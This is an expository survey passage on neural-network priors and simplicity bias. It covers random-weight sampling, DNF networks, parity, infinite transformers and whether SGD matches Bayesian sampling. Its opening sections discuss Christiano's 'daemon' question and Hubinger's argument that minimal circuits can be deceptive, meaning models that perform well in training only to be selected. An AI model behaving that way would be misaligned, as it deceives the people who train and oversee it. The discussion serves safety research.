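In *Open question* (2018), Christiano attributes the problem with Solomonoff induction to "too much compute" and asks whether it disappears if one selects for computational efficiency alone. Specifically, he asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a task can be a "daemon", his word for an agent that predicts well only as a means to its own ends and may stop doing so when circumstances change. Counting gates is more like a linear penalty on time than a logarithmic one.

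Christiano suspected that the smallest circuits contain no daemons, because a circuit containing a daemon could be made smaller without doing worse on the test. Suppose a daemon uses 1,000 gates to work out the right answer and another 200 to decide whether giving that answer serves its aims. If it decides "yes" on every test input, the 200 gates can be replaced with a constant "yes". The resulting circuit is smaller, does equally well on the test, and can never decide to give a wrong answer.

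In a real circuit, the same gates might contribute to both the answer and the decision, and someone could scramble the circuit cryptographically to hide what each part does. Christiano points out that no efficient procedure could then turn every daemon into a smaller circuit that still solves the problem. A proof would therefore have to show that the smaller circuit exists without giving an efficient way to find it.

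The question also needs a better definition of "daemon" and a restriction on the problems it covers. For example, if the task is to predict the moves of a player with aims of its own, even the smallest circuit may have to reproduce that player's reasoning. Christiano didn't think the question very important in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, but he hoped answering it would produce concepts useful for harder problems.

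### Hubinger's construction

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues analysed trained models that are themselves optimizers. One danger is that such a model behaves well in training only because this helps it to be selected. Hubinger applied this idea to Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), and argued that the smallest circuit can be deceptive.

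Hubinger accepts that a deceptive model has to spend extra time checking whether training is over, so penalising slower models puts it at a disadvantage. But the smallest circuit for a varied set of tasks might contain a learning algorithm, and the fastest learning algorithm doesn't necessarily produce the fastest model. For example, it may be quicker to search for a short program that does well than for a fast one. If short programs tend to be deceptive, the circuit may find and run a deceptive one.

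The formal version represents each task as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another and earn rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The construction has five steps:

1. Take a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit with a good enough average score first searches for a policy and then runs it. A typical task is to classify an image after seeing some labelled examples.
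2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.
3. Combine all the tasks into one large task. Each attempt starts in one of the original tasks, no action leads from one task to another, and the rewards stay the same.
4. A circuit gets a good enough score on the large task exactly when its average score on the original tasks is good enough. The smallest circuit for the large task is therefore the same one as before.
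5. This circuit runs a deceptive policy when it starts in the task from step 2. There is thus a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends on the assumptions in steps 1 and 2. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive" or the fact that the circuit performs a search, so it would work equally well with any other property in place of "deceptive". Hubinger agreed, but answered that the two assumptions are plausible because the circuit performs a search.

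Another commenter asked why, in step 1, the smallest circuit would search for a policy when it could contain the right one from the start. Hubinger answered that storing a separate solution for every task takes more gates as the number of tasks grows, whereas a learning algorithm can handle new tasks without getting larger. For example, Hubinger doubted that any stored table would beat gradient descent at finding the lowest points of many bowl-shaped functions.

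The number of tasks might have to be very large, since a circuit also needs gates for every step of the search. A circuit that tests 10,000 candidate policies on 100 examples each, using 50 gates per test, needs 50 million gates for the tests alone. If each task has its own 50-gate policy, there must be more than a million tasks before this circuit is smaller than one with all the policies built in. The threshold would be lower with a more efficient search and higher if the policies shared gates. The commenter suspected that a combination of good shortcuts would usually beat a general search.

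Hubinger and the commenters sometimes treat "smallest circuit" and "fastest program" as the same thing, but the two can differ. A very wide circuit can be enormous and still finish quickly because many of its gates work at once. A huge lookup table may therefore do well if measured only by running time, but badly if measured by number of gates.

Step 2 assumes that the search sometimes produces a deceptive policy. Hubinger argues for this on the grounds that many short programs are powerful optimizers, and that most simple objectives they might pursue differ from what their developers want. His argument is an informal sketch, much like the malign-prior argument. The assumption would fail if the smallest circuit searched only for other smallest circuits and those were safe. Hubinger calls the difficulty of arranging this "forwarding the guarantee" and doesn't resolve it. He concludes that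 a penalty on computing time can't prevent deception by itself, though it might be part of a solution.

Christiano, Xu and Hubinger report no experiments on trained networks in these posts. Xu mentions that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to the prior implicit in neural networks, but Hubinger cautions that the argument about short programs doesn't straightforwardly apply to actual machine learning systems.

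## The distribution of functions in randomly weighted networks, 2018–2025

The neural network prior is easier to investigate than the ideal priors, where the arguments concern programs that nobody has written down. Anyone can draw random weights, check which function the network computes, and repeat. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis, at Oxford, did this on a large scale. Later work explained some of the patterns they found and measured how much these depend on the network's design.

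Let N be the parameter-function map, which takes a setting θ of all the weights to the function N(θ), and let p(θ) be the probability density of the random weights. Then

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. P(f) is the share of weight space that computes f, with likelier weights counting for more.

### Counting functions of seven bits

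The experiment in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* used a ReLU network (activation max(0, z)) with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and one output. A network of this size can compute all 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) Boolean functions of seven bits. This follows from a lemma in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, which shows that two hidden layers of n + 2^(n−2) + 1 neurons each are enough for n input bits. For n = 7, that is 40 neurons per layer.

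Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew 10^7 settings of the weights from each of several distributions, and 10^10 from one of them, and counted how often each function appeared. When they ranked the functions from most to least common, the probabilities closely followed

P = 1 / (128 ln 2 × rank)

The functions' probabilities follow a form of Zipf's law, in which the second most common item is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. The most common function has a probability of about 1%, whereas a uniform prior would give it 3 × 10^(-39). Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect on the curve of probability against rank.

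If the law holds down to the last rank, P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude. This is an extrapolation, since a sample of 10^10 covers only the first ten or so. Under the fitted law, about 100 million functions are common enough to appear at least once on average in such a sample. Together they have only about a fifth of the total probability, so most draws produce a function too rare for anyone to measure its frequency.

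To compare probability with simplicity, the researchers scored each function's 128-bit output table with a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression. This method reads a string from left to right and replaces each repeated stretch with a reference to an earlier occurrence. A string that compresses into fewer pieces gets a lower score and counts as simpler. In a sample of 10^8 draws, every function with a high probability had a low score. Probability also correlated with the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, and with two measures of how easily changing the input alters the output.

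They found a similar pattern in a four-layer convolutional network, a type used for images. The full table of such a function is too large to list, so they looked only at how random networks labelled 1,000 CIFAR10 images. Labellings with a higher estimated probability had a lower critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes lie around the images.

### The simplicity-bias bound

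The argument behind Levin's coding theorem also applies to networks, so a function with a high probability must be simple. If each weight has finitely many possible values, a program can compute P(f) for every function by trying every setting of the weights, then build a prefix code in which f has a codeword of about −log2 P(f) bits.

A program for f therefore needs only this codeword and a part that is the same for every function. The fixed part describes the layout of the network, the distribution of the weights and the number of inputs. If it takes c bits, then K(f) ≤ −log2 P(f) + c, which rearranges to

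P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

The fixed part can be short even if the network is large. The network in the experiment has 2,001 parameters, including biases, but its layout takes one line to describe.

Since K is uncomputable, Valle-Pérez and colleagues used a version that Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived in 2018 for input-output maps in general:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(f) + b)

Here K̃ is a computable stand-in for K, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. The bound had already worked well for very different maps, including one from RNA sequences to their folded shapes and one from financial mathematics.

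The evidence that networks are biased comes from the sampling experiment, not the bound, which would hold even if all 2^128 functions were equally likely. As Valle-Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, the argument for the bound shows only what form a bias will take if there is one.

The bound also limits probability only from above, so a simple function can still be rare. But most of the total probability can't lie far below the bound. Take a = 1 and b = 0, and suppose about 2^k functions have a score of k bits. Those at least 20 bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most 2^k × 2^(−k−20), or about one in a million, for each value of k. A randomly drawn function therefore usually has a probability close to the bound. This doesn't apply to a particular function chosen in advance, such as one a developer wants the network to learn.

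Replacing K with K̃ further weakens the derivation from the coding theorem, because a table can have a short program without containing any repetition that a Lempel-Ziv compressor can detect. For tables of only 128 bits, the constant c may also be as large as the differences in K between functions, for the same reason that the choice of universal machine matters so much at this size. The coding theorem therefore gives a reason to expect the pattern, but the close fit to Lempel-Ziv scores is an empirical finding.

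### Two reasons for the bias

The simplest network, a perceptron, has no hidden layer. It outputs 1 when w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n is positive and 0 otherwise. Let t be the number of inputs for which it outputs 1. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* shows that if the weights are independent and symmetric around zero, every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 is equally likely. "Low entropy" in the title means that one output is much more common than the other.

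This can be proved by fixing the sizes of the weights and letting only their signs vary. Let S be the set of inputs with negative weights. Replacing x_i with 1 − x_i for every input in S turns the weighted sum into the total size of the weights whose new inputs are 1, minus the total size of the weights in S. The perceptron therefore outputs 1 for exactly those sets of inputs whose total is larger than that of S. All 2^n possible sets S are equally likely, and each has a different number of sets above it when they are ranked by total, so t takes each value from 0 to 2^n − 1 exactly once.

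With seven input bits, the function that always outputs 0 has a probability of 1/128. All the functions that output 1 on exactly 64 of the 128 possible inputs also have a combined probability of 1/128. If each output were chosen by a coin toss, the function that always outputs 0 would have a probability of 2^(-128).

The other reason for the bias is that similar inputs tend to get the same answer. If each bit is coded as −1 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, every input is a vector of the same length. A perceptron with normally distributed weights gives two inputs different answers with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. For two seven-bit inputs that differ in one bit, cos θ = 5/7, so the probability is about 25%, compared with 50% for a table filled in by coin tosses.

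Hidden layers change the angle. If a layer of ReLU neurons is very wide and has no constant terms, an angle θ between two inputs becomes an angle θ′ with

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

Each random ReLU layer reduces the angle between the representations of two inputs. After ten such layers, two inputs that differ in one bit get different answers only about 13% of the time. A deeper random ReLU network is therefore more likely to give neighbouring inputs the same answer. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* also cites a 2018 paper by De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, in support of such a bias.

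### Order and chaos

The sampling experiment couldn't establish whether networks learn well because of their simplicity bias, since changing the weight distribution barely changed the bias. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* avoided this problem by replacing ReLU with tanh, a smooth function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Greg Yang and Hadi Salman had reported in 2019 that larger random weights weaken the simplicity bias in tanh networks.

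The angles explain why. Large weights push almost every tanh neuron close to −1 or 1, so that it acts like a switch. In the limit of very large weights, the formula for a wide layer becomes

cos θ′ = 1 − 2θ/π

and small angles now grow. After ten layers, two inputs that differ in one bit get different answers almost 50% of the time, so the output is close to a table of coin tosses. Physicists call this the chaotic regime, and the one in which small differences shrink the ordered regime. In a ReLU network without constant terms, by contrast, multiplying every weight by the same positive number only rescales the output. Its sign stays the same, and so does the function.

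The researchers used networks with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 neurons, and sampled the weights 10^8 times at each of several standard deviations σ_w between 1 and 8. At σ_w = 1, P(f) was similar to that of a ReLU network. At σ_w = 8, the bias was weaker but still strong. They estimated that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

Even a factor of 10^25 isn't enough to make most draws simple, because complex functions are so numerous. About 2^K functions have a complexity of K bits. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(-K), their number and their probability cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. At σ_w = 1 the measured distribution over complexity was nearly flat. If the probability falls only as 2^(-0.9K), the functions with a complexity of 128 bits are together 2^10, or about a thousand, times as likely as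 those with 28 bits. At σ_w = 8 the draws consisted overwhelmingly of complex functions.

The weaker bias also made trained networks generalize worse. The researchers trained both kinds on 64 of the 128 rows until they made no errors, then tested them on the rest. The σ_w = 1 network made far fewer errors on simple targets. It typically learned functions simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 network learned more complex ones. In 10,000 samples with 100 training rows, the σ_w = 1 network produced no solutions with a Lempel-Ziv complexity above about 70, and the σ_w = 8 network produced none below that. Both did badly on very complex targets. Larger initial weights also increased the test error of tanh networks on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR10.

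This experiment is better evidence than the original correlation because the researchers changed the prior while keeping the data and training method fixed. But changing σ_w also changes where training starts and how easily it proceeds, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the prior. The experiment does establish that simplicity bias depends on the activation function and, for tanh, also on the size of the initial weights, so it isn't a property of all neural networks.

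### Networks that are an OR of ANDs

A Lempel-Ziv score is not directly connected to a network's structure. In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) found a small network for which they could define complexity in terms of the weights. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025) gives the details.

Any Boolean function has a disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an OR of ANDs. For example, XOR is

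(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Each AND is a clause, and each appearance of a variable or its negation is a literal, so this formula has two clauses and four literals. Each hidden neuron in the network represents one clause. Its weight for a variable is 1 if the clause contains the variable, −1 if it contains the negation, and 0 if it contains neither. The neuron adds a constant, 1 minus the number of weights that are 1, so that its output is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. The output neuron returns the OR of the clauses, or the negation of that OR.

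XOR then needs the hidden weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and OR can use (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are the same weights as in the two-neuron network used to introduce P(f).

Every setting of the weights corresponds to one formula, apart from the order of the clauses. The number of non-zero weights in the first layer is the number of literals, so the DNF complexity of a function, K_DNF, is the smallest number of such weights needed to compute it. A hidden layer of 2^(n−1) neurons is enough for every function of n bits, because either the function or its negation outputs 1 on at most 2^(n−1) inputs, and one clause can cover each input.

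Mingard defines P(f) by drawing each first-layer weight from −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability and negating the result half the time. With two inputs and two hidden neurons, OR has a probability of 4.5/81 and XOR 2/81, so OR is 2.25 times as likely. With four inputs, 10^8 draws produced all but 631 of the 65,536 functions. Functions with a short DNF were usually more common, but functions of equal DNF complexity could have very different probabilities.

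An example with seven input bits and 64 hidden neurons explains the spread. Each of the 128 possible inputs makes a random clause true with a probability of about 6%, so it makes between three and four of the 64 clauses true on average. Only about 2% of inputs make none of them true, so a typical random network gives the same answer on all but about three inputs.

A function that is 1 everywhere except on one particular input fits this pattern. It needs seven literals and has a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The function that returns the first input bit needs only one literal but is much rarer, with a probability of about 2^(-101). A single clause without that bit would change the function, so nearly all 64 neurons must have a weight of 1 for that bit.

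Mingard's scaling laws confirm that this isn't limited to seven bits. −log2 P(f) grows roughly as t × (4/3)^n for a function with t exceptions to a constant answer, and roughly as k × 2^(n−1) for a function that depends on the parity of k of the inputs. Like a low Lempel-Ziv score, a low DNF complexity therefore permits a high probability but doesn't guarantee it.

### Parity

Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the n input bits are 1, has a short program that flips one stored bit each time it reads a 1. The program takes about n steps, so Kt is low as well as K. Parity also has a small circuit, a tree of n − 1 XOR gates. For seven bits, the tree takes 24 NAND gates.

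Its DNF, however, needs 2^(n−1) clauses for n bits. Changing any one bit changes the parity, so a clause that left out a variable would be true for inputs of both parities. Every clause must therefore contain all n variables, which means it covers only one input, and half of the 2^n inputs have odd parity. Parity on seven bits needs 64 clauses with 448 literals, the most that any function of seven bits can need. On 64 bits it needs about 9 × 10^18 clauses, although the circuit has only 252 NAND gates.

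With seven inputs and 64 hidden neurons, the discrete network computes parity only if each neuron represents a different one of the 64 clauses. No weight can be 0. The probability is

P(parity) = 64! / 3^448 ≈ 2^(-414)

Parity is 2^286 times less likely under this network than under a uniform prior, which would give it a probability of 2^(-128). Adding neurons would make parity even less likely, because each one would also have to represent a correct clause or have only zero weights.

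Mingard trained networks of this kind with a random search that approximates sampling from P(f) given the training data. With up to 96 of the 128 rows, the search eventually learned parities that depended on up to four of the seven bits. It never did better than chance on parities of six or seven bits. Adding weight decay, which here penalises the number of non-zero weights, improved the results for parities of up to four bits but not for larger ones. For the parity of all seven bits, more data lowered the accuracy on unseen rows. A likely reason is that every neighbour of an unseen row has the opposite answer, so a learner biased towards giving neighbours the same answer makes more errors as it sees more of them.

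The figure of 2^(-414) applies only to the discrete network. With real-valued weights, seven hidden neurons are enough to compute parity, because they can respond to the number of 1s in the input and the output layer can combine their outputs with alternating signs. A deeper network could also imitate the tree of XOR gates.

But a function with a small deep circuit isn't necessarily likely in a random deep network. Flipping any one bit of an input changes its parity, and the 128 inputs form 448 pairs that differ in one bit. To compute parity, a network must give different answers to the two inputs in every one of these pairs. In a wide random ReLU network with ten hidden layers, each pair gets different answers only about 13% of the time. In this respect, adding layers makes parity less likely, even though deeper networks can compute it efficiently.

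### Which complexity does P(f) track?

A function whose table repeats a few stretches has a low Lempel-Ziv score, and it usually also has a short program, a fast program and a small circuit. The correlation between Lempel-Ziv score and P(f) therefore can't show whether the neural network prior is closer to the Solomonoff prior, the Levin prior or a circuit prior.

Only functions on which these measures disagree could settle the matter, and such functions are hard to study with seven input bits. Suppose a 40-bit program runs for 2^30 steps and prints a 128-bit table with no visible pattern. The Solomonoff prior gives this table a probability of at least 2^(-40) and the Levin prior at least 2^(-70), but a Lempel-Ziv compressor would treat it as random. A sample of 10^10 networks can't reliably detect a function whose probability is below about 2^(-33). Even if P(f) matched the Solomonoff prior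 on this table, the function would probably not appear in the sample.

Parity is simple by program length, runtime, circuit size and Lempel-Ziv score, but random networks rarely compute it, so none of these measures can predict P(f) for every function. Parity's Lempel-Ziv score is low because its output table, which begins 0110100110010110, is repetitive. Each added input doubles the table's length, and the new half consists of two blocks that have already occurred. A Lempel-Ziv compressor therefore needs at most two more pieces per doubling, or at most 14 for the whole 128-bit table for seven inputs.

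Copying a number is another example. A program copies a number by repeating one instruction for each bit, while a fully connected network needs separate weights for each bit. If the network is trained only on odd numbers, the last bit is always 1, so "always answer 1" fits that bit as well as "copy the input" does. Learning to copy the other bits doesn't make the network more likely to copy the last one, so it may fail on even numbers. Recognizing palindromes is difficult for a similar reason.

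Sterkenburg objects to a different step, from the Lempel-Ziv result to Solomonoff's theory. The supplement to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* qualitatively compares Solomonoff induction with learning with simplicity-biased networks, because both keep all hypotheses and favour simple ones exponentially. Sterkenburg doubts that it is useful, or even meaningful, to treat the measured prior as a proxy for Solomonoff's, since every prior favours simplicity in some code.

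The Lempel-Ziv result isn't trivial, since the measure existed before anyone sampled the networks and could have failed to match. But the neural network prior and Solomonoff's clearly differ on parity.

Zipf's law doesn't show that the network prior matches the Solomonoff prior either. Mingard argues that the Solomonoff prior also follows this law for large ranks, and that a learner needs a prior of roughly this shape to learn efficiently. If the probabilities fall more slowly with rank, complex functions dominate, and if they fall faster, many functions become too hard to learn. However, the law describes only how quickly the probabilities fall, not which function has which rank, so two priors can have identical curves even if one ranks parity among the most probable functions and the other ranks it among the least.

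### A limit on computing time in infinite transformers

Tasks whose inputs can grow without limit reveal more about runtime than functions of a few bits do, because no fixed table can store all the answers. *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) studies such tasks for the transformer, the type of network used in current language models.

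A transformer is said to capture a task if, after training on inputs up to some length T_0, it can learn to handle any greater length T from a number of additional examples that grows no faster than log(T/T_0). A transformer that had memorized patterns typical of short inputs would need many more examples.

They then consider transformers whose layers are infinitely wide. Such a network can approximate any function, so a failure can't be due to a lack of capacity. In this limit, the average prediction of a Bayesian learner whose prior is the distribution of random networks has an explicit formula:

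f(X) = Σ α_i k(X, X_i)

The sum runs over the training examples X_i. k(X, X_i) measures the similarity between random networks' outputs on X and X_i, and the coefficients α_i come from the training data. A formula of the same form describes a common idealization of gradient descent.

This formula is an algorithm for the task, and Davidovich and Ringel calculate how long it takes. Estimating one value of k by random sampling takes about T³ steps. Since the number of examples grows only logarithmically, the whole sum takes about T³ steps times some powers of log T. If the transformer has captured the task, the algorithm solves it on nearly all inputs, so an infinitely wide transformer can't capture a task that requires substantially more time. If finite networks approach the infinite limit quickly enough, the bound falls to about T². Davidovich and Ringel find this assumption reasonable and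 prove a version of it for one training method, but not in general.

This bias differs from a bias towards short programs. The same short program can handle inputs of every length, so K doesn't grow with T, but the program's runtime does. The bias also differs from Levin's gradual penalty. At T = 1,000, increasing the runtime from T³ to T⁴ steps adds only about 10 bits to program length plus log runtime. In the infinite transformer, the same increase can turn a task that the network might capture into one that it can't.

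Davidovich and Ringel's experiments only partly fit the theory. Transformers captured sorting and a task that required them to find and continue an earlier pattern, and on average they also captured searching for a three-symbol string. As the bound predicted, they failed to capture parsing with a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building nested phrases. But they also failed to find the shortest path through a network of points and the minimum cut that splits such a network in two. The bound permits both tasks, yet even transformers with 40 layers didn't capture them. A limit on runtime is therefore at most part of the bias. The theorem also concerns the predictions of trained or Bayesian learners on ever longer inputs and doesn't assign P(f) to any individual function.

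## Whether training follows that distribution, 2020–2026

The measurements of P(f) are for networks with random weights, but developers train their networks. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether training favours the same functions. They hypothesised that SGD finds a function about as often as it appears among random networks that fit the training data.

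Let S be the training data. By Bayes' rule, a function f that fits S has the posterior probability

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S. Let P_SGD(f | S) be the probability that SGD arrives at f when it starts from random weights and stops once the network makes no errors on S. The hypothesis is then

P_SGD(f | S) ≈ P_B(f | S)

For the two-neuron network, P_B gives OR a probability of about 96% after the three examples, so SGD should arrive at OR in about 96 of every 100 successful runs.

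If the hypothesis is false, comparing P(f) with the Solomonoff, Levin and circuit priors loses much of its relevance to trained networks. SGD might tend to find functions it can reach in small steps, even if they occupy little of the weight space. But even a rough match would be useful. If SGD changed the odds between any two functions by a factor of at most 1,000, it could reverse OR's 26-to-1 advantage over XOR, but not the estimated 10^25-to-1 advantage of the simplest functions over the average one in the chaotic tanh networks.

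### Counting trained networks

To estimate P_SGD, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10^4 and 10^6 networks on the same data, each starting from different random weights. They stopped each run after the first epoch (a complete pass through the training data) that ended without training errors. They recorded how each network labelled a fixed test set of 50 or 100 examples, and counted how often each labelling appeared. Two networks that label the test set identically count as the same function, even if they disagree on other inputs.

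All the tasks had two possible answers, such as whether a handwritten digit from MNIST is odd or even, or whether a film review is positive or negative. The researchers used fully connected networks, convolutional networks and, for the reviews, a recurrent network. They also tried four variants of SGD, including Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

P_B is harder to estimate because a random network is very unlikely to fit the training data. If each label were a fair coin toss, the chance of fitting 10,000 training images would be 2^(-10,000). Mingard and colleagues therefore used the limit of infinitely wide layers, as Davidovich and Ringel later did for transformers. In this limit, a random network's outputs on any set of images follow a joint normal distribution, with correlations given by a formula. This distribution over functions is called a Gaussian process.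 Mingard and colleagues conditioned it on the training labels, sampled outputs for the test images a million times, and converted each output to a label by its sign.

P_SGD and P_B matched most closely for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on 10,000 MNIST images. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 ways to label the 100 test images, so the average labelling has a probability of about 10^(-30). For the common labellings, P_SGD and P_B typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of labellings had 90% of the probability under both methods. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

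This match is less surprising than the number of labellings suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images were roughly independent, and each image had its own probability of error. If SGD and the Gaussian process misclassify the same few images at about the same rates, they will therefore give similar probabilities to all the common labellings. Labellings with many errors were too rare under SGD to measure, and the researchers acknowledge that they are conjecturing that SGD disfavours them as strongly as P_B does.

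The match also became much weaker when they randomized 20% of the training labels. The labellings that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the probability under the Gaussian process but only 24.3% under the optimizer, so about three-quarters of the training runs ended in labellings that never appeared in the Gaussian-process sample. The average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

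Mingard and colleagues explain both results with an informal argument about basins of attraction. A function's basin is the set of starting weights from which SGD reaches it. If some functions occupy vastly more of the weight space than others, their basins are probably larger too, and other influences on training are too weak to reverse the order. Randomizing labels shrinks the differences in volume, so other influences matter more. The argument is plausible but not a proof, and it suggests that P(f) predicts training best when one kind of function dominates.

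### Guess and check

Another method, called guess and check, does not assume infinite width. It draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it fits every training example, and otherwise tries again. This samples from P_B exactly, but the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of examples. Fitting 32 images labeled by coin toss would take about 4.3 billion guesses on average.

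*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2022) compared guess and check with SGD on pairs of image classes, with 2 to 32 training images. Both methods used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights. It could fit the training images perfectly and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. But the networks found by guess and check had a test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that among weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy far more volume than those that don't.

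Chiang and colleagues grouped networks by loss, the measure of error that SGD reduces, before comparing them. Enlarging the weights of a ReLU network can reduce its loss without changing its answers, so they first rescaled the weights to a standard size. They acknowledged that SGD would do much better without the grouping, because most networks from guess and check have a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the similarity depended on SGD's starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. This produces large outputs, so the gradient almost vanishes as soon as the labels are right, and SGD stops making progress. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with Kaiming initialization, the usual method, which uses smaller weights in wider layers. They trained 2,000 networks to tell 0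 from 7, using 16 images:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| SGD, weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, Kaiming initialization | 96.3% |

Guess and check does equally well with either range of weights, because rescaling a layer doesn't change the network's predictions. P(f) is therefore the same for both SGD rows and can't explain the almost 13-point difference between them. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already fitted the data, yet SGD improved the test accuracy of almost all of them.

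One reason is that SGD continued for 60 epochs in these experiments. After the labels are right, SGD can still lower the loss by moving the boundary between the classes further from the training images. In guess and check, any boundary that separates the classes is enough, however close it is to the images. In the closest match that Mingard and colleagues found, the Gaussian process was fitted to outputs of −1 or 1, which is stricter than requiring the right sign. This may account for part of the disagreement. However, they also found a strong, though looser, correlation when they required only the right labels.

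Peleg and Hein's results suggest that some effects of network size come from SGD and others from the architecture. Widening the network made SGD more accurate but hardly affected guess and check, so the benefit came from SGD. Adding layers made guess and check less accurate, and SGD either got worse too or stayed the same. They attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They expect depth to help with more data, but couldn't test this because guessing would take too much computation.

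Theoretical results differ for matrix factorization, in which a model represents a table of numbers as a product of matrices. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess and check generalizes worse as width increases, eventually falling behind gradient descent, and that guess and check generalizes better as depth increases. The effect of network size on typical solutions evidently depends on the task and the type of network.

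### Larger data sets and the volume hypothesis

Physicists have methods for estimating volumes that are too small to find by random sampling. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of them to a small network that separated points on a spiral. Among the networks that fitted the data, the most common had very high test accuracy. In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this approach to larger data sets and networks with up to a million weights. They treated each weight as a particle moving along a line, and estimated the volume of weight space for each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the most common networks generally outperformed those that SGD found. This advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one example it disappeared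 when the network was wide enough.

These results support the volume hypothesis but count against the claim that SGD samples from P_B. If typical networks that fit the data outperform trained ones, SGD must be selecting atypical networks. Grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it generalizes, is an extreme case. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares it to cooling a liquid so fast that it gets stuck as a glass, because the optimizer reduces the loss too quickly and gets trapped among weights that don't generalize. The most common networks had an especially large advantage over trained ones in grokking.

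SGD and random sampling could have the same test accuracy and still favour different functions. So accuracy is only an indirect test of the Bayesian-sampler claim, which is about the probability of each function.

### Estimating the density of states

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that Peleg and Hein's results differed from those of Yang and colleagues because Peleg and Hein had used far less data. Pakman and colleagues therefore studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, divided equally among the ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

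Every weight in their networks was either −1 or 1, so a network with N weights had 2^N possible settings, and the volume of a region was the number of settings in it. The base network had one convolutional layer and 75,958 weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had about twice as many weights. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings that give A correct answers on the training set and Q on the test set, which physicists call a density of states.

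The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates g by a random walk through the settings:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, and calculate the new values A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current pair of accuracies by a factor greater than 1.

Suppose fitting networks with 75% test accuracy are a million times as numerous as those with 80%. An unweighted random walk would almost never reach the second group. With the correct g, the algorithm always accepts a move from 75% to 80% but accepts a move back only once in a million proposals, so it spends equal time in both groups. Nobody knows g in advance, so all estimates start equal. Step 3 raises the estimate wherever the walk has just been, which makes it less likely to return. Once the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, the algorithm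 replaces the factor with its square root and repeats the process. The factor starts at about 2.7 and ends below 1.00001.

To save time, Pakman and colleagues divided the range of accuracies among several walks, which occasionally exchanged networks. They considered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracies in a ten-percentage-point range that included the peak. The longest calculation still took 645 hours.

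For networks without training errors, g falls so steeply on either side of its peak that a random draw would almost certainly land close to it. The accuracy at the peak therefore represents random sampling. In the following table, the first figure is this accuracy and the second is the average for full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training images at every step (both in percent):

| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
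|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

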